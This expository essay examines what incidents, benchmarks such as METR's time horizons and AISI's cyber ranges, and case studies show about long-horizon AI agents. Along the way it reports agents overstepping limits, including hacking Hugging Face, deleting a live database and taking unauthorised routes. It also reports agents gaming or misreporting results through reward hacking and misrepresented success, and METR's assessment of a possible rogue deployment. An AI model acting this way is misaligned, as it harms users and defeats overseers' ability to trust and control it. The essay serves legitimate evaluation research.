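# What Incidents, Benchmarks and Case Studies Can Show About Long-Horizon AI Agents

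## Long-horizon capability and the three kinds of evidence for it

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to take a series of actions towards a goal, with little or no human direction between steps. The tools may include a web browser, a command line, a company's chat system or a payment account. People now leave agents working for hours or days, most often on software, and want to know how long and complex a project an agent can complete. They look for the answer in benchmark scores, reports of incidents where an agent did something dramatic and unwanted, and detailed case studies of single long projects.

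An incident during a long deployment does not by itself show that an agent can carry out a long project. Suppose a company gives an agent a week of server maintenance and nobody checks on it until Friday, by which time it has got into an unrelated system and altered the records there. The agent may have spent the week on one long piece of connected work, or it may have done short chores until Friday morning and strayed in the last ten minutes. People who hear about the incident may still conclude that agents can now carry out week-long projects. Real incidents invite the same conclusion. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of coding agents, cites as a sign of rising stakes an internal OpenAI agent that hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026.

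Experts also interpret the same incidents differently. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Mitchell objects to the phrase "going rogue" because people had built the agents to find software exploits and put them in flawed or permissive surroundings. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation company Apollo Research, is more struck that agents repeatedly took routes their operators had not authorised. Mitchell's point is about what people asked for and allowed, while Hobbhahn's is about what agents tend to do, and neither establishes how long a project the agents could have sustained.

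### Agents, runs and the records they leave

A language model on its own turns input text into output text. To act, it needs a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The scaffold passes the model a description of the situation, carries out the action in the model's reply, feeds back the result and repeats the process. Many papers use the word "harness" instead, and they differ on whether "agent" includes it. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, treats the agent and harness as separate, whereas *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus its harness. *The Horizon Gap* also reports that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better scaffold, so a claim about how long a task a model can do is incomplete unless it specifies the scaffold.

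A run is one attempt by one agent at one task. It leaves a transcript, which records the agent's actions, the tool outputs and, where available, the agent's written reasoning. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examined which parts of a transcript contain evidence of ability, using benchmarks on which models already score near the top. The researchers removed the first, middle or last third of each transcript and found useful evidence in all three. In some domains, the reasoning and the tool interactions contained evidence of ability, but the agent's messages did not. In those domains, an agent's closing message, or a journalist's paraphrase of it, may not be enough to judge the agent's ability.

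The three kinds of evidence are produced in different ways. In a bounded benchmark, evaluators choose a fixed set of specified tasks beforehand, run agents on them many times in a controlled environment, and score the runs by a set rule. They know how many attempts each agent made. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes one such procedure. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, adjusts the scaffold on a small set of practice tasks, launches six independent runs at each task in a larger set, about 1,000 runs in all, and then looks for runs that passed without doing the task as intended. The result is a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, at which METR would predict the agent to succeed with a stated probability, usually 50%.

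An incident is an event, not designed as a measurement, in which an agent did something unwanted that people later noticed and reported. Some definitions are narrower. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) cites the OECD's, which requires that harm occurred, and notes that others include near misses. Before an incident can serve as evidence, someone has to notice it, disclose it and select it. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. METR took 18 of them from its own capability evaluations, where it had found more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating. It picked the most interesting after a quick, ad hoc review. Another 24 came from public documents, mostly Anthropic's, and companies shared the last two anonymously. Evidence can also disappear before anyone looks for it. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety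 & Security Chapter*, which contains the text of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, warns that information leading up to a serious incident may be lost, overwritten or fragmented by the time anyone learns of it.

In a case study, researchers follow an agent through one long project and judge it mainly by reading the transcript closely. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "open-world evaluation" for a planned test of this kind, and describes one in which an agent had to develop a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded, with one avoidable human intervention when it lost track of where some credentials were stored. When Anthropic used agents to find security flaws in the Firefox browser, the main purpose was to ship fixes. Kapoor and colleagues would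 count such an effort as a case study only where someone has documented the agent's role systematically and in public.

### What makes a task long

Long-horizon capability is an agent's ability, under stated conditions, to complete tasks that have many dependent steps, would take a skilled person hours, days or longer, and cannot be split into independent short pieces. The dependence between steps is the most important part of this definition. METR illustrates it with mathematics problems. Solving a thousand separate one-hour problems is a one-hour task done a thousand times, not a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each take one. The same goes for searching a ten-million-word text for a few particular facts. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

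Other researchers reach a similar view from different starting points. *SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark set in seven business environments, describes workflows in which later activities depend on earlier outputs and on changes to shared state. Wang, Wen and colleagues call a task long-horizon, whatever its number of steps, if the result depends on the agent remembering the current state, keeping linked parts consistent or recovering from setbacks as the work goes on.

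Simple arithmetic shows why dependence between steps matters. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will solve about 99 of 100 unrelated one-step problems, and the one failure affects only that problem. If the 100 steps instead form a chain in which any error ruins the result, the chance of success is 0.99 to the power 100, or about 37%. Real agents can notice and repair errors, so this formula is too pessimistic, by an amount that depends on how well they make repairs. Wang, Wen and colleagues studied 95 failed runs by six systems of cooperating agents. In 72% of the runs, the transcript contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on it. These figures rely on annotation by a language model, and a sample of only failures cannot show how often agents catch their mistakes. Still, a long task clearly requires agents to catch and repair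 errors in a way that a series of short tasks does not.

There is a real disagreement about tasks made by joining others together. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, measure a task by its intrinsic horizon, written H\*, the smallest number of effective actions with which an optimal agent could complete it. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 has an H\* of 8, however many clicks a particular agent needs. One of their ways to lengthen a task is to combine independent tasks into a single workflow, whose horizon is then

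H\*(combined) = H\*₁ + H\*₂ + … + H\*ₖ + ε,

where ε stands for the extra actions of coordination, such as checking that work on one part has not disturbed another. By this measure a thousand unrelated problems make a very long task, and by METR's they do not. Only ε could make the combination long in METR's sense, because only ε reflects any dependence between the parts. METR's criterion suits the question of long projects better, since an employer could hand the unrelated parts to a thousand short-lived agents and lose nothing.

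Chen and colleagues also warn against confusing a long horizon with a long context or long-term memory. A long horizon is a property of the task, a long context is a property of the model, which can take in a lot of text at once, and long-term memory is a property of the whole system. A scaffold that keeps good summaries can let a model with a short context complete a long task, and a system may remember a user's preferences for years without ever facing a long task.

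### What long-horizon capability is easily mistaken for

Running time is the measure most easily mistaken for long-horizon capability. METR says that a time horizon is not the length of time an agent can act autonomously, and that agents typically work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Much of a long run may also be idle. Cloudflare, which sells hosting for agents that persist for weeks or months, says in *Long-running agents* that agents spend most of their time waiting for users, tools, approvals or scheduled wake-ups. The App Store agent cost about $1,000 to run, of which $25 went on development and the rest on checking whether Apple had finished its review.

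A long unattended run also doesn't show that the work got done. *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy?* (Gorman, 2026), a blog post by a software trainer, examines people's claims that their agents built complex software over hours or days without help. Where Gorman was reasonably sure that nobody had intervened, he found that the agents had not done the work reliably and that the owners often did not know the code was broken. He concludes more broadly that reliable long-horizon coding by autonomous agents is highly improbable, which would take much more than a trainer's experience to establish. His narrower point, that the length of a run is no evidence of the quality of the product, holds even if that conclusion is wrong.

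Counting actions has a similar flaw, because a high count is often a sign of trouble. Wang, Wen and colleagues describe a run in which an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague where to find some code, copy the code and start a server. The agent sent the question to the wrong person and then reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting. Only two of the run's 98 actions changed anything outside the agent. Wang, Wen and colleagues also point out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. Wang, Bai and colleagues make the same point about an agent that takes 50 actions on a simple task because it keeps failing at one part of it.

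Damage depends heavily on what an agent can access. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes an agent with remote access to a user's machine whose unintended changes left the computer unusable. With read-only access, the same lapse would have gone unnoticed. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, a catalogue of 487 publicly disclosed events, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) separate harm from what they call demonstrated capability. They record as real harm a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleting a live database in July 2025. They classify the finding that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data as a demonstration, because nobody documented a customer who was harmed. "Capability" in their scheme means that an exploit is feasible, whether it takes one step or a hundred.

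Autonomy is harder to separate from long-horizon capability, because some definitions include it. *Goal-Aware Dynamic Multi-Agent Collaboration for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) defines long-horizon tasks as ones that require agents to work autonomously with limited human intervention. It seems better to treat human help as one of the conditions that a capability claim has to include. An agent that consults an engineer every evening may still carry out a two-week project in which each day's work depends on the previous day's. An unsupervised agent may spend a year answering unrelated customer queries, which would not demonstrate long-horizon capability.

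### Four invented cases

Suppose an agent works for an hour on a supplier contract, sends off the draft and waits ten days for a reply. The run lasts ten days, but the task is still an hour long. The agent needs the draft and the correspondence to resume work when the reply comes, but a database in the scaffold can store them. If the reply opened a negotiation in which every offer depended on the earlier ones, each round would make the task longer, but the waiting between rounds still wouldn't.

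An agent might delete a company's database with one command at the end of a nine-hour session. Any agent with the right permissions could have issued that command in its first minute. The nine hours before it might show long-horizon capability if the agent was doing connected work that was going well, but the agent might equally have been handling forty small requests from a user. We can tell which only from the transcript, since the size of the loss doesn't show how the agent spent the session.

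The case that best fits the definition is two days of debugging in which each fix depends on the last, but even here elapsed time is weak evidence of capability. The work is considerable if a skilled engineer would have needed three weeks, but if the engineer would have needed only an afternoon, the agent mostly went in circles. The agent also has to finish the task. If it makes forty dependent changes and leaves the system broken, it has attempted a long task without showing that it can complete one.

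In the last case, a thousand agents search a large archive in parallel. Without shared notes, this is METR's search through ten million words, a short task done a thousand times. If the notes only keep two agents from reading the same folder, the task is still short, because someone could have assigned all the folders at the start. But if a name found in one folder determines which folders are worth opening next, and what turns up there changes the question again, nobody could have assigned the work beforehand, and the search as a whole is long. The capability in that case belongs to the whole system of agents and notes rather than to any one agent.

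### Capability, reliability and propensity

Even when a task is clearly long, "the agent can do it" may mean several things. Suppose a firm asks an agent to move its customer records from an old database to a new one, which would take an engineer about three days. The agent's capability is whether it can finish the job under stated conditions, including its scaffold, budget and amount of help. If it finishes in 12 of 20 attempts, its reliability, or how often it succeeds under those conditions, is 60%. Suppose also that some records do not fit the new format and nobody has told the agent what to do with them. An agent that often deletes them has a propensity to do so, meaning a tendency to act in a certain way without being asked. An agent that handles the migration well could have a strong propensity to delete records, and one that never gets past the first day could have a weak one.

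Some definitions of capability include reliability. A philosophical account that *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) takes from Harding and Sharadin holds that a system has a capability if and only if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) similarly treats capability as a regularity in behaviour, never as the outcome of a single sample. By either standard, one finished migration would not establish that the agent can migrate databases. Kapoor and colleagues, however, accept that a single success can show that something is feasible, though it may be little evidence of how a typical attempt would go. Stating the number of successes and attempts avoids the ambiguity, because it distinguishes an agent that has finished a task once in 20 attempts from one that finishes it 19 times in 20.

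An average success rate also doesn't show how consistently an agent succeeds at each task. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures this consistency by running each task several times, taking the success rate p, computing (2p − 1)² and averaging over tasks. A task scores 0 when the agent succeeds half the time and 1 when it always succeeds or always fails, so an agent that fails every time also gets the highest score. The paper's definition of reliability also covers robustness to changed conditions, how well the agent predicts its own failures, and how severe those failures are. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, the paper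 found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

Propensities behave differently in the mathematics as well. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) gives the informal contrast: a capability is what a system can do, a propensity what it tends to do. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, make it exact. In the standard model the probability of success is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the system's ability, b the difficulty of the task, a the steepness of the curve and σ the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. More ability always helps. For a propensity they multiply two such curves,

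σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ)),

and rescale the product so that it peaks at 1 midway between a lower limit b₁ and an upper limit b₂. Too little of the tendency hurts and so does too much. Their illustration is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth most on average; a reckless system takes the third and a timid one the first, though both may be able to do the sum. In tests on six model families, propensities and capabilities together predicted behaviour better than either did alone.

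In ordinary use, a propensity appears as the rate at which a behavior occurs. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% of them, or roughly 170. That rate does not measure how long a task the agents could have completed honestly.

### Why deployers, safety teams and lawmakers need the distinctions

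A firm that wants an agent to handle its database migrations cares first about reliability, and also about how bad the failures are. Rabanser and colleagues define a safety score as 1 minus the probability of a violation times its average severity, where a minor violation counts as 0.25 and a grave one counts as 1. An agent that wipes the customer records in one run out of 50 scores 0.98, and so does an agent that makes a minor slip in four runs out of 50, though few firms would consider the two equally bad. Partly for this reason, the researchers leave safety out of their overall reliability average, where the ordinary runs would obscure a rare catastrophe.

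People who design safeguards need to know the most an agent can do, because a harmful plan may need to succeed only once. They also need to know whether the agent is likely to try. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) sorts its evidence into means, motive and opportunity, which correspond roughly to capability, propensity and the weakness of the safeguards. METR concluded that AI companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but lacked the means to make one highly robust. The reassuring part of that finding depends on the agents' limited capability, so it weakens as models become more capable, even if their propensities don't change.

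European rules already use some of these terms but draw the categories differently. The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for providers of the most advanced models to meet their duties under the AI Act. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, it requires providers to examine a model's propensities and affordances (what its surroundings allow it to do) as well as its capabilities. But the law firm BCLP, in *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, reports that the Code lists "lack of performance reliability" as a propensity, alongside lawlessness and discriminatory bias. A provider could therefore put an agent that often botches a migration in the same category as one that deletes records unasked, although the two problems need different remedies. The Code's deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the harm, with two days for a serious and irreversible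 disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. The deadline for such a disruption would be the same whether an agent caused it with one command or worked towards it for a week.

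## How benchmarks measure task length, and what their scores establish

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of the length of tasks an agent can complete. METR introduced it in March 2025 because ordinary benchmark scores are hard to interpret. A score of 60% means little to someone who hasn't seen the questions, and the strongest models soon get nearly every question right, so one test rarely suits both an early model and a recent one. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed human working time as a common scale. On that scale, OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) had a 50% horizon of 2 seconds, and its o3 (2025) had one of about 110 minutes.

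### Timing people, running agents and fitting a curve

METR starts with a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can score. The shortest, such as picking the shell script out of four files, take people a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes them 9 minutes, and making a tool for testing trading strategies run about thirty times faster takes 8 hours. The original suite had 170 tasks, and METR later enlarged it to 228.

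METR measures a task's length by timing professionals as they attempt it. They have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives one very slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the task counts as four hours long, whereas an ordinary average would give five. Kwa and colleagues drew on more than 800 timed attempts totaling 2,529 hours. Where nobody succeeded, or METR had no usable times, it relies on an expert's estimate.

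Each agent then attempts each task six times, or about eight times in the original study. Each attempt counts as a success or a failure. If a task is scored on a scale, METR sets a pass mark that represents human performance. On the seven machine-learning research problems in the original suite, the pass mark is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

METR checks for reward hacking, which means passing a task without doing it as intended. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, staff flag others by hand, and several people review the flagged runs before deciding how to score them. METR also checks whether the agents had a large enough token budget to finish.

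Each agent now has a success rate on each task, and each task has a length. METR relates the two with a logistic curve:

P(success) = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here t is the length of the task in human time, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, β is the steepness of the curve, and σ is again the logistic function. When the task is as long as the horizon, the difference in logarithms is zero, and σ(0) is 50%. A shorter task makes the difference positive and raises the predicted chance of success. Because the formula uses logarithms, only the ratio of t to h matters. If two agents' curves are equally steep, one with a one-hour horizon has the same predicted chance on a two-hour task as one with a ten-hour horizon has on a twenty-hour task.

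METR's software finds the values of h and β that make the agent's actual results most probable. Some tasks are close variants of each other, so METR groups them into families and weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size. Four variants of one task therefore count as much as two unrelated tasks. To calculate the confidence interval, the software redraws families, tasks and runs at random thousands of times and refits the curve each time.

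Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent has a 16-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length. A four-hour task is two halvings below the horizon, so the predicted chance of success is σ(0.6 × 2) = σ(1.2), or about 77%. A 64-hour task is two doublings above the horizon, so the predicted chance is σ(−1.2), or about 23%. To find the 80% horizon, we start from the odds. An 80% chance means odds of four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. Dividing that by 0.6 gives 2.31 halvings, which reduce 16 hours to about 3.2 hours.

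The table compares this agent with a second invented one that has the same horizon and a curve twice as steep.

| Length of task | Predicted success, slope 0.6 | Predicted success, slope 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% | 99% |
| 4 hours | 77% | 92% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 64 hours | 23% | 8% |
| 80% horizon | 3.2 hours | 7.2 hours |

Both agents have a 50% horizon of 16 hours, but on four-hour tasks the first would fail nearly 25% of the time and the second about 8%. The agents that Kwa and colleagues tested had curves more like the first agent's, which is shallower. Their 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

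A firm might want a success rate of 99%. The shallower curve in the table would put the 99% horizon at about five minutes, but METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. It would need many more very short tasks to measure them, and a few broken tasks or a different method could change the result substantially.

### What a horizon in hours means

An agent with a two-hour horizon may succeed consistently on some two-hour tasks and fail consistently on others, rather than having an even chance on each. METR's GPT-5 agent had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but its results varied from run to run on only about a third of the tasks near that length. If it had had an even chance on every task near that length, six runs per task would have given mixed results on about 97% of them.

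Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a similar pattern in METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks. If every run were independent and its chance of success depended only on the model and the length of the task, the runs would have all succeeded or all failed in about 60% of the sets of repeated runs. The actual share was 83%. Much of the uncertainty in a predicted 50% chance of success therefore comes from not knowing which task the model will face. An employer with a particular two-hour job in mind would learn more from a few trial runs on that job than from the published horizon. For the same reason, METR learns more by adding a new task than by repeating an old one.

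A task's measured length also depends on who is timed. Kwa and colleagues gave agents a small set of real issues from METR's own code. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as the code's maintainers did. The agents' success rates were about what the contractors' times would predict, and lower than the maintainers' times would suggest. At those ratios, a job that takes a contractor four hours would take a maintainer between 13 and 48 minutes. METR therefore advises readers to interpret task lengths as the time a new hire or freelancer with little knowledge of the project would need. A manager who reads "four hours" as half a day of an experienced employee's work may expect far too much of an agent.

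Equal proportional increases in time horizon don't always mean equal progress either. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult each task was for the models and plotted difficulty against human time. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but it hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it would need to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is a tenfold increase. Allowing for this flat stretch also improved predictions on tasks they had held back from the fit.

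A time horizon measured on one kind of work does not apply to other kinds. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. It has found similar exponential growth in other domains, but from different starting levels, so a 16-hour horizon on its software tasks does not establish a horizon for, say, running a marketing campaign.

### Where the measure runs out

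On 8 May 2026, when METR added a result for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results page, it also added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its 228-task suite. To measure a horizon well, evaluators need easier tasks that the agent usually completes and harder ones that it usually fails, and METR had few of either kind at the upper end. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take people eight hours or more, and none would take more than 30 hours. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 tasks, and the lengths of the other 26 were estimates.

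METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a time horizon of 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader. But Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. He concludes that the apparent acceleration might have been a statistical artefact. David Rein of METR also described the measurement at the time as "extremely noisy".

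Even that interval leaves out some sources of error. Opus 4.6's 50% horizon, for example, depended partly on how often the model failed very short tasks. In a note on its statistical choices, METR replaced the model's occasional failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with successes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change could only improve the model's record. It fell because failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve became steeper and the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to just over two hours.

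When METR fitted other plausible curves to the same results, the 50% horizon for recent models fell by up to 35% and the 80% horizon rose by up to 100%. The choice of tasks mattered at least as much. About 15% of the suite is public, and leaving out those tasks reduced Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model had done very well on a handful of public machine-learning research problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those problems, and METR suspects the drop reflects how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

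Errors in the human times could make the horizon estimates too high or too low. METR calculates that about 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. The tasks with the longest recorded times are more likely than others to be overestimates, just as the highest scorers in an exam are more likely to have been lucky. Correcting for this might lower the horizons of the best models by about 30%, though METR couldn't rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

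On the other hand, METR's averages leave out people who tried a task and failed, so they probably understate how hard the task is. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. We don't know how far the two corrections would offset each other, so a figure such as "12 hours" is best read as somewhere between several hours and a few days of work.

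Cheating caused a more serious measurement problem a few months later. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. METR usually counts cheating runs as failures, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them left no data on several of the most informative long tasks and gave an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

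A run in which the agent cheats doesn't show whether it could have done the task honestly, so more statistical care would not have settled the matter. Scoring the run as either a failure or a success assumes an answer. METR accepted none of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks, but it based that judgement on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR reports that it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

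METR published its newest measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but the models did worse on work that called for judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

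Longer tasks extend the range a benchmark can measure, but other difficulties remain. Nguyen and Fithian had warned a month earlier that the relationship between difficulty and human completion time might change beyond 30 hours. Difficulty could level off again, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, or rise more sharply. The weak results on judgement raise another problem, because METR's formula predicts success from task length alone. It would give the same prediction for a week of debugging and a week of designing evaluations, even if agents nearly always managed the first and nearly always failed the second.

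### A test that repeats one long task

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a result that counts successful runs instead of estimating a time horizon. AISI gave agents a single fixed objective in Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network it had built. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, and an unrelated infrastructure fault ended one more. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median cost of a successful run was $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

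Twelve successes out of twelve is strong evidence of a high success rate, though not of a perfect one. An agent that succeeded 78% of the time would still complete all 12 runs in about one of every 20 such tests. Neither Astra model failed a completed run, so the test can't show how much harder a network either could have managed. METR has the same problem when a model solves the longest tasks in its suite.

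The test conditions limit the claim further. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and that the network had no active defenders, human or AI. The models therefore did not have to avoid detection or finish before somebody shut them out. An agent that always succeeds when nobody intervenes might rarely succeed against a competent security team, and these runs do not measure how often it would.

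A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended, so the result doesn't show that they could have gained that access themselves. AISI plans to test future agents from starting positions both outside and inside the network. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre considered the result a significant step up, but cautioned that it does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation.

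METR could not reliably place GPT-5.6 Sol on its scale, but this test still shows a difference between that model and two later ones, which succeeded in every completed run under the same conditions in which GPT-5.6 Sol failed. The missing defenders and extra access make the task easier than breaking into a real company, but they don't explain why only the newer models succeeded.

### What a bounded score does establish

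A benchmark that reports both successes and attempts lets readers work out how much luck could have affected the result. AISI had earlier tested models on an easier simulated network, where reaching the final objective took 32 steps. Claude Mythos Preview reached it in 3 of 10 attempts, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65% for its true success rate. AISI could narrow this wide range with more runs.

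AISI also counted partial progress on that network. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, completed 16. No model before Mythos Preview had reached the end, so a pass rate would have given Opus 4.6 a zero, the same score as a model that could not get past the first step.

A success rate is a direct observation of what agents did on the tasks and under the conditions that the evaluators specified. AISI's figures come from particular simulated networks, and METR's come from a few hundred tasks, most of them in software. Anyone who applies these figures to other work also has to argue that the work is similar enough, which more runs or a better curve can't establish.

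Comparisons between models are usually more reliable than the time horizon measured for any one model. Kwa and colleagues explain that if the tasks in the suite happen to be unusually easy for their length, every model's horizon rises, so they are more confident in the growth rate than in any single horizon. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis supports this. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between one person and another would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

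The growth rate is more sensitive to the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its suite to 228 tasks, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the set of models used for the estimate also changed slightly.

Comparing models' time horizons also requires using the same tasks and software for every model. When METR ran its original tasks on new evaluation software, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly worse than before, while three other models showed no clear difference. METR's new task suite raised GPT-5's estimated horizon from 138 minutes to 214, though the model had not changed. Someone who compared GPT-5's new figure with another model's old one could mistake a change in the test for a difference between the models.

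## Why a benchmark score can be too high or too low

An evaluator can give every model the same tasks, run each one many times and still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is how well a score measures the ability people take it to measure. Roig (2025), in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's remark that a lawyer's job isn't to answer bar exam questions all day. A model's exam score may reflect its legal knowledge fairly well but still be a poor guide to how it would handle a client's case.

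Kapoor and colleagues argue that agent benchmark scores reflect accidents of the test environment as well as the ability being tested, and that these accidents can raise or lower a score. Suppose an agent can do 50 of a benchmark's 100 tasks. Leaked answers let it pass 10 of the others, and a faulty login page makes it fail 10 that it could have done. It scores 50%, which is correct only because the two errors cancel out. If a later model with the same ability found 25 leaked answers and the login page was still faulty, it would score 65%.

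### What pushes a score up

A task specified precisely enough for a program to score can also be used to train a model. Developers improve models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. Kapoor and colleagues point out that these training tasks look more and more like benchmarks, and that Harbor, a leading evaluation platform, is also a training platform. Even if developers keep a benchmark's own tasks out of training, the model may have trained on very similar ones. Optimizing for a score can also make a model less useful. For example, a model scores higher on multiple-choice medical questions if it guesses whenever it is unsure, but a doctor needs to know when it is unsure.

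A benchmark score can be too high because the answers were in the model's training data. Roig recounts a test of OpenAI's GPT-4 on problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems that had appeared before 5 September 2021 but none that appeared later, which strongly suggests that it had memorised the earlier ones. Current agents can often search the web during a run, so they may also score too high by finding answers that weren't in their training data.

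Scoring rules can also accept work that a person would reject. SWE-bench asks agents to fix real issues in open-source software and counts a fix as correct if it passes automated tests. Chen and colleagues cite studies in which weak tests or leaked solutions accounted for a substantial share of reported SWE-bench successes. Kapoor and colleagues cite an audit that applied a stricter standard, whether a project's maintainers would accept the agent's code. A maintainer might reject a fix that passes every test because it breaks something the tests don't cover or is hard to maintain. Kapoor and colleagues consider this kind of review a partial remedy. It makes the score a better measure of useful work, but it doesn't show the most an agent could do with more help or money.

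Real work also tends to come with less information than a benchmark task. OpenAI's GDPval, a 2025 test of professional work, puts every detail the model needs in the prompt. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* describes GDPx, a test released by the research firm SemiAnalysis on 2 November 2026, in which agents must find the details themselves. In one finance task, they have to find the facts about a company buyout in about 2,000 files. The best model passed 12% of GDPx, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. The tasks are also long, with a default limit of eight hours, so missing context can't explain all of the failures.

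### An audit of fifteen benchmarks

In July 2026, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, examined how often shortcuts distort the scores of agents. They call a benchmark's protocol valid if an agent needs the intended ability to earn the score. The protocol includes what the agent can see, what it can change and how its work becomes a score. To show that a run's score is misleading, an auditor has to establish that the protocol exposed a shortcut, that the shortcut affected the result, and that the score overstated the agent's ability. Usually this means that the agent used the shortcut, though a faulty scorer can also give credit for nothing. Where the researchers had a fair comparison, they measured the inflation as

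G = S(exploit) − S(intended),

the score with the shortcut minus the score on the same task without it.

The researchers collected 2,385 transcripts and other run records from 15 benchmarks. Software picked out suspicious passages, and a language model judged each one against the task's rules and cited evidence, which the researchers checked against the records. On 53 runs that people had labelled by hand, this method caught 29 of the 38 in which the agent had copied from a source and wrongly flagged 2 of 12 honest solutions, so the resulting counts are approximate.

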